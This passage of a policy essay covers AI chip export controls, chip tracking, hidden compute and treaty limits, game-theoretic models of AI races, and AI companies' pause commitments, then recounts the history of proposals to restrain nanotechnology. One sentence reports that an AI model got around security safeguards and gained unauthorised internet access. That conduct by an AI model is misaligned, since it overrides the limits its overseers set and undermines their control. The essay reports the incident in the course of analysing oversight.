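Turchin and colleagues concluded that chip factories, of which there were then about 200, were the scarcest thing AI developers need. But far fewer companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it.

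Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, since investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale.

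A leak of 450,000 chips would be about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide. A government that wants to keep a rival behind may be able to tolerate that. The same leak would be far more serious under a treaty to prevent dangerous AI, because that many chips are enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers that existed in early 2026.

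Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without smuggling anything. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule applies only where there is "knowledge" that the chips are going to such a data centre, so enforcement depends on sellers and data centres checking who their customers are.

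Export policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US controls, suspended for a year a rule that extended them to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Two months later it began to judge applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). By December 2026 Congress was close to passing three bills that would tighten the controls again, and Nvidia had stopped selling China its H200, the best chip it had a licence to sell there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

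These controls show that governments can restrict chips, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead, not to slow AI in general. For example, one condition of the January rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number that go to American customers. The limit rises with American sales, so the rule can preserve a lead without slowing anyone down. To buy time for safety, governments would have to limit their own companies as well.

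### Locating and monitoring chips

One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track where their chips are. The semiconductor industry's trade group called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman who worked on the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

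In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the server by delaying the reply, but not nearer. Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that this method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them.

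Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system for checking what chips are doing, which location alone does not reveal. Every advanced chip would sit in a monitored building. Inspectors would watch power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the owner's declared work to check that it gives the same result. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could cut the power. New chips would go straight from the factory to such buildings. Because so few factories make these chips, governments could also halt production as a last resort.

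### Finding hidden chips

Finding chips that their owners never declared would be harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. These limits apply when owners are not trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips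 or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

Whether such a facility matters depends on where governments set the limit on training runs. Of four recent treaty proposals, one would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden facility would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

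| Hidden chips | Chance of detection by satellite | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High, unless very well hidden | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Good, unless hidden | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Inspectors could enforce the loosest limit fairly well, because breaking it within a useful time would require a large facility. They would struggle to enforce the strictest limit, because someone could break it in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that satellites would probably miss.

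As training methods improve, governments would gradually have to move from the loose limit towards the strict one. If the computation needed to train a given model halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today will take about 10²⁴ in ten years. A limit on chips alone might therefore work for years, but not for many decades.

To make the slowdown last longer, governments would also have to slow research into training methods, which is much harder to verify. Scher cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models from 2024, which found that researchers had developed around half of the models' new techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale.

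Scher lists 28 ways to check on research. Some rely on people, such as whistleblowers who are offered rewards and asylum, or permanent inspectors like those who have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Others use AI to search a company's code for forbidden experiments without showing inspectors its trade secrets. He estimates that only tens of thousands of people can contribute much to frontier AI, and that a legal ban might cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its present level, though he calls this speculative. If methods then improved at a tenth of the assumed speed, the limit on chips would last a hundred years instead of ten.

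AI agents could undo most of that gain. Anyone with a copy of a capable agent could run as many researchers as their hardware allowed, although governments could monitor agents closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face for monitoring people. One option on Scher's list is for governments to prevent the development and spread of AI that can do AI research. That gets harder the longer they wait, because companies already use AI agents for part of this work. Governments therefore have a reason to put controls on research in place well before a late pause begins.

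## How restraint can favour less careful developers

Controls that bind only some developers can change who builds a technology first. Developers who take its dangers seriously will tend to be the ones who hold back, so the lead may pass to people who take them less seriously. The world would then get a more dangerous version of the technology, perhaps only slightly later.

### The argument in 1986 and 2001

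Drexler applied this argument to countries, comparing a national ban on nanotechnology and AI research to unilateral disarmament. He thought such a ban would be riskier than giving up nuclear weapons. A state can use nuclear weapons to destroy a country but not to occupy or govern it, so people without them could still resist an invader. He expected resistance to fail against a state with advanced nanotechnology or AI.

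He also explained why such bans appeal to campaigners. Stopping a local polluter makes a town's air cleaner whatever other towns do, and people expect a research ban to work the same way, even though a country that stops its own research is still exposed to everyone else's.

Some leaders of AI companies now make a similar argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it.

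In 2001 Yudkowsky extended the argument beyond countries. If governments outlawed AI research, or if respectable people came to see it as irresponsible, he expected the most advanced project to belong to a "fringe group, rogue state" or some other faction that cared much less about Friendliness. He thought a ban would also harm safety work, because researchers could no longer spread ideas about Friendly AI through universities, and the remaining projects would go into hiding, where nobody could press them to take care. Meanwhile, computing power would keep growing.

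He objected to Joy's repeated statement that "we" must relinquish these technologies, because humanity does not act as a single group. He wanted anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing worldwide to abolish nuclear weapons first as a test, since those have few or no civilian uses. He also expected that people campaigning for a ban would not plan for its failure, and so would not notice if they were helping unsafe AI to arrive first. That may be true of people who want to give up AI for good, but people who ask only for a delay already assume that AI will come.

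Yudkowsky thought that stopping development makes sense only if a delay of a few years is worth letting a noncompliant state or faction develop the technology first. In 2001 he was sure it was not, though he later changed his mind about halting AI. Restraint has had such effects before. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, and some stem-cell researchers moved abroad when the United States restricted their funding.

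### When stopping raises the risk

Suppose one AI developer is more careful than its rivals. It has a 60% chance of finishing first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. The others have a 40% chance between them, with a 30% risk. The overall risk is

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 18%

If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, one of the others finishes first and the risk rises to 30%. Stopping therefore helps only if it brings the others' risk below 18%.

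Extra time might lower the other developers' risk from 30% to 18%. That would take almost five years if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, or a little over two if it cuts the risk by a fifth. But a developer that stops when it is a few months ahead of its nearest rival delays the technology by only a few months, unless its decision persuades other companies or governments to slow down too.

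The careful developer could also slow down without stopping. If more work on safety cut its chance of finishing first from 60% to 50%, the other developers would contribute 15 percentage points of risk instead of 12. The overall risk would still fall if the careful developer reduced its own risk to below 6%.

| What the careful developer does | Its chance of finishing first | Its own risk | Others' risk | Overall risk |
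|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Stops, and others carry on as before | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stops, and others halve their risk | 0% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Slows down and uses the time well | 50% | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| Races, but is less careful than it thinks | 60% | 25% | 30% | 27% |

In the last row, stopping adds only three percentage points of risk, which one year of safety progress at a tenth a year would offset. The case for staying in the race therefore depends on a large difference between the developers, and a developer arguing for staying in is badly placed to judge that difference.

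It also assumes that the others' 30% is fixed. They may be taking such large risks because they are racing against the careful developer.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

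A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, even the least capable team can match the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own.

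In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. Teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

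*s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table gives the risk in this case and in two cases where teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
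| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams nearly always do. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

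Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it lets teams react to one another. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so at full enmity a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes an 80% risk. This is a problem for treaty supporters, because inspectors who show that rivals are keeping an agreement may also reveal how close those rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. They suggest that teams merge, share technology or agree on common aims.

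In this model, the race usually becomes safer when a team leaves. With µ and enmity at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls from 80% to 75% when one of five teams leaves. When one of two leaves, it falls from 50% to zero, because the remaining team has no reason to skimp on safety. The worked example gave the opposite result because one of its developers was unusually careful, whereas all the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk. A developer that resembles its rivals can therefore reduce the risk somewhat by leaving, especially if its presence was making them hurry.

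The model also assumes that any team could make its AI completely safe if it went slowly enough. If nobody knows how to make AI safe, even a team with no rivals left could cause a disaster.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

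The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were ahead also tended to play more safely, but that result was weaker and could be due to chance.

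If developers behave the same way, restraint could spread among them just as risk-taking does. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their risks endanger everyone.

### When one optimist is enough

A dangerous technology can arrive too early even if everyone able to build it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which affects the whole world.

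If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20 actors and a 5% chance for each, this comes to 64%. With five actors it is 23%.

A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or biased. Suppose the project has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project worthwhile, and with four actors the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who decided in 1859 that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

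The unilateralist's curse helps explain why restraint by careful actors may achieve little. Suppose nineteen actors each have a 1% chance of going ahead and a twentieth has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 59%. If all nineteen careful actors promise never to go ahead, the chance is still 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less ready to do so than their own judgement suggests. Each actor could, for example, imagine being the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the project still looks worthwhile. In one of their examples, a person who alone can act should go ahead with any project whose estimated value is above zero, but if four people can act, each should require an estimated value of at least 1.

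The same reasoning applies to a company that joins the race because it thinks others would be less careful. If several companies estimate how safe their own methods are, the highest estimate is probably too high, just as the winning bid in an auction often is. The developers most eager to race for the sake of safety are therefore likely to be less safe than they believe.

The curse can also defeat agreements to slow down. If a treaty needs every country's consent, the country with the lowest opinion of it can block it, even if all the others are right to want it. A promise to pause only if every rival does so has the same weakness.

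The 64% figure depends on the actors judging independently. Real developers read the same research and watch one another, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who ignored the consensus have often done good. But a rule that would have held back useful inventions may still suit projects that could cause extinction, since people can abandon an ordinary invention that turns out badly.

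### Races not worth winning

People who use the less-careful-developer argument usually assume that winning the race is better than losing it. Grace tested this assumption with three simple games. In each, two players decide whether to give up one unit to build something. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other player's units. In the second, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the ordinary arms race. The table gives the payoffs for one player, Alice.

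| Game | Neither builds | Only Alice builds | Only her rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Certain destruction | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the ordinary arms race, Alice does better by building, regardless of what her rival does. If destruction is certain, she never gains by building, even if her rival has already started. In the third game, she should build only if her rival does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, so they could keep an agreement without much enforcement, provided that each believed the other understood the danger.

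With Grace's payoffs, Alice should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. In between, she should copy her rival. But extinction is surely much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 100 units from extinction instead of ten, Alice would have a reason to build first only if the chance of destruction were below about 8%. Even then, if her rival was already building, she should join at any risk up to 90%, because in this game a second builder does not add to the danger. If racing made both players less careful, that limit would be lower.

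Grace also built a more complicated model in which each player divides their effort between safety and speed, and one player's safety work partly protects the other. In one of her examples, AI built without any safety work carries a 7% risk of doom. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely than Alice to misuse AI that works. Alice's safety work is half as useful to the rival as it is to her. In the model, Alice does best by putting all her effort into safety. Her chance of winning drops from 50% to zero, but the rival gets halfway to full safety, which cuts the risk of doom from 7% to 3.5%.

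Grace's friends objected that giving up building to work only on safety would be a poor choice if the rival ignored the research. In the worked example, the careful developer could make this switch if its published methods cut the others' risk by more than two-fifths. A cut that large seems possible if the methods are cheap and also improve products, but unlikely if they slow developers down.

Grace's friends, like Drexler, also worried about what a rival would do with safe AI. She replied that most people with so much intelligence at their disposal would probably create something good. Her friends feared that a foolish government might use AI to make its present values permanent. This is a serious reason to want a particular side to win, but it is also a reason for enmity, which makes teams less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

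Grace also questioned who "we" are. If only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, China could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree. So even if the argument shows that American policymakers have no good options, Chinese policymakers may have a very good one, provided they also fear AI.

### How far behind the followers are

The danger from stopping also depends on how far behind the rivals are and how they keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. Following saves Chinese companies effort because they can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that someone else has shown to work, or steal secrets.

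Some of this copying may be on a large scale. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model.

If followers rely on copying the leader's new models, they slow down when it does. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader stops completely. If the follower stayed at full speed, it would catch up in six months. If it moved at only half speed without new models to copy, it would take a year. After that, it would be ahead and have nobody to copy.

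Followers would lose even more ground if American companies kept developing models but released them later. In ChinaTalk's example, copying is worth six months of progress. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer for new models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. Limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, according to the article. It concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

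That forecast is untested, and Chinese companies have shown little interest in slowing down voluntarily. They released 16 models in a single month after Amodei called for a slower pace. A DeepSeek engineer rejected his proposal because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

A single company can pause for much less time than a country can without losing its lead. Amodei said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the leading company stopped for six months, another American company would probably overtake it before any Chinese company caught up. That would worry people who think the leader is unusually careful, but it would not lead to the outcome Drexler feared, in which an authoritarian state gets ahead.

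A developer that pauses, even briefly, gives up more progress when the field is moving fast. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have made in three months the year before.

A leading AI company can spread careful practices to its rivals, but it also makes AI arrive sooner. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company can show that careful practices work, and others then adopt them to compete for staff and customers. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and name a particular Anthropic practice as the reason, those companies soon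 become much more interested in it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less well than from first place. Mowshowitz's view is close to the last row of the worked example's table, where the careful developer is only slightly safer than the others. The race would then have to improve the others' practices a great deal to make up for the time lost by racing.

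### What developers say about pausing alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more capable models, once required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to carry out the necessary safety procedures, even if other developers continued. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued in the new version that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

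Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument in 2001, but the less careful developers he described were fringe groups and rogue states rather than competing companies.

Other leading companies have taken similar positions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. The head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

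If every developer has such an exception, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them. After one company releases a risky model, a second can relax its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same, even if none of them believes the result is safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that changing the policy also made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future, because Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He also credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that later went into state laws. This is some of the best evidence that one company's restraint can change what others do, although persuading them to stop is much harder than persuading them to write a policy.

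Companies have since held back for short periods. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after a model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company was already planning a policy on the speed of AI research.

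Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He thinks developers should slow down without giving up the lead, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table. Whether the delay lowers the overall risk depends on how well Anthropic uses the time. It is moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, though smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

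Nobody outside Anthropic can easily verify its pause. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches complains that only the company knew the original training date and that only the company will decide when its safety work is good enough. Rivals who cannot verify a pause have little reason to match it. The article also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Amodei said that in an earlier delay, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months.

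Companies may also need the government's help to slow down together, because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This would remove the fear of losing to another American company, but not to a Chinese one. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and didn't delay Chinese companies at all, a six-month lead would last two or three generations of models. It would last longer if American companies also released their models later, leaving Chinese companies less to copy.

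## The attempt to restrain nanotechnology, 1986 to today

Drexler warned about self-copying machines in 1986, but the idea of restraining nanotechnology reached a wide public only in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) treated nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics as one problem because the products of all three might copy themselves.

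Like Drexler, he thought these technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Companies were developing them for profit, and individuals or small groups might be able to misuse them without a large facility. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. He also expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for intelligent robots.

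Joy rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield able to destroy replicators might attack the biosphere by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting both the technologies and the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, and an ethical code under which scientists would report violations.

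Joy's remedy looks doubtful given his own account of the danger. If dangerous work needs no large plant or rare material, inspectors have little to look for. He admitted that verification would be difficult but thought the problem could be solved, and gave few details.

### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would keep developing nanotechnology but would not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, or anything that carried its own instructions for copying. He took some comfort from the record of computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. But people can restore a crashed computer from a backup. Kurzweil expected a much more vigorous response to replicators that could kill. He was probably right, but the response would help only if it came in time.

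The philosopher Max More rejected Joy's proposal outright. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and argued that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people. He also objected that it would harm the sick and the old, and described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people had stopped noticing. More disagreed with Joy partly over values, writing that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate.

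John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked people's influence on technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected every home to have a small nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of damaged reactors then drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them. Brown and Duguid expected society to shape nanotechnology in the same way. They had worked with Drexler at Xerox and accepted that his simulations showed molecular devices to be possible in theory, but they said nobody had described a practical way to build working machines from them.

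They were right that useful molecular machines were probably decades away. They were equally calm about AI, but much less accurate. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, and the social forces that slowed nuclear power have so far done much less to slow AI.

### Design rules for replicators

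Some of nanotechnology's supporters had already begun writing rules. The Foresight Institute developed its guidelines during and after a 1999 workshop where scientists met people from defence, law and environmental groups. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) reprints the main principles. Under these principles, replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should discourage evolution, keep copied information free of errors, and limit and trace the spread of any self-copying system. Developers who followed the rules might get cheaper insurance, and only those who accepted them should have access to the most powerful tools.

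Engineers could meet the first of these principles in at least two ways. In a "broadcast architecture", proposed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, replicators receive each copying instruction from a central computer instead of storing their own, and they stop if the connection breaks. Engineers could also make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin", as Drexler had suggested. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Merkle, concludes that these methods almost eliminate the possibility of replicators copying themselves outside a highly artificial setting. Neither method would stop someone who wanted to build a weapon.

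Version 4 of the guidelines was a set of Foresight Institute scorecards for self-assessment, and Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, presented version 6. Nobody has built the kind of replicator that the strictest rules were meant to govern, so the guidelines have never had a real test. They may have made good habits more likely if the technology ever comes, but they can hardly have delayed it.

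### How quickly grey goo could spread

Freitas also produced the first detailed estimate of the grey goo danger. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, started with the smallest machine he thought could live on biological matter. It would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines, or 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first one. If every new part started work as soon as it was finished, the time needed would be

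100 seconds × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds

which is a little over two hours. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that converting a kilogram of matter would release about 100 megajoules. If the machines consumed the biosphere in two hours, they would give off an average of about 30 kilowatts per square metre of the Earth's surface, more than a hundred times what the planet absorbs from the sun, so they would be impossible to miss. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months, which Freitas thought would leave plenty of time to mount a defence.

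Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough. One of his own cases makes this look optimistic. Solar-powered machines floating in the air could dim sunlight by 1%, roughly the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect, after 1.85 days and block it completely after two. That would leave about three and a half hours to respond. Better dust monitors might give more warning, and the machines would multiply more slowly once they were shading one another. But Freitas's defence was a fleet of nanorobots, launched from a million sites, that would drag fine nets through the atmosphere, and one sweep would take about a day. Somebody would have to build that fleet before the attack, so a world without advanced nanotechnology of its own could do little with the warning.

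Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. Computer simulations could continue, and so could biological work, which already had safety rules. He also called for satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and for a long-term research programme on defences. The moratorium was unusually well targeted, since it would have stopped very little useful work. Governments did not adopt it, but nobody was close to doing the experiments it would have banned.

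### What the ETC Group asked for

The best-known call for a moratorium came from the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had fought genetically modified crops. Later accounts often misstate its demands, partly because they changed.

In 2002, the Foresight Institute reported that the ETC Group had asked for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as tiny particles for coatings and cosmetics, because it worried that the particles could enter living cells. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) separately argued that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. The accompanying press release mentioned only the moratorium on commercial nanomaterials. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (April 2003) extended the proposed moratorium on nanomaterials to laboratory work with materials that nobody had tested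 for effects on health, safety and the environment.

The trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2003) distinguished between the two January demands, but other sources did not. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* described a moratorium on research, and The Kurzweil Library's *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (2003) described one on both research and commercialisation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology condemned a halt to all nanotechnology research in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), but the ETC Group had not proposed one.

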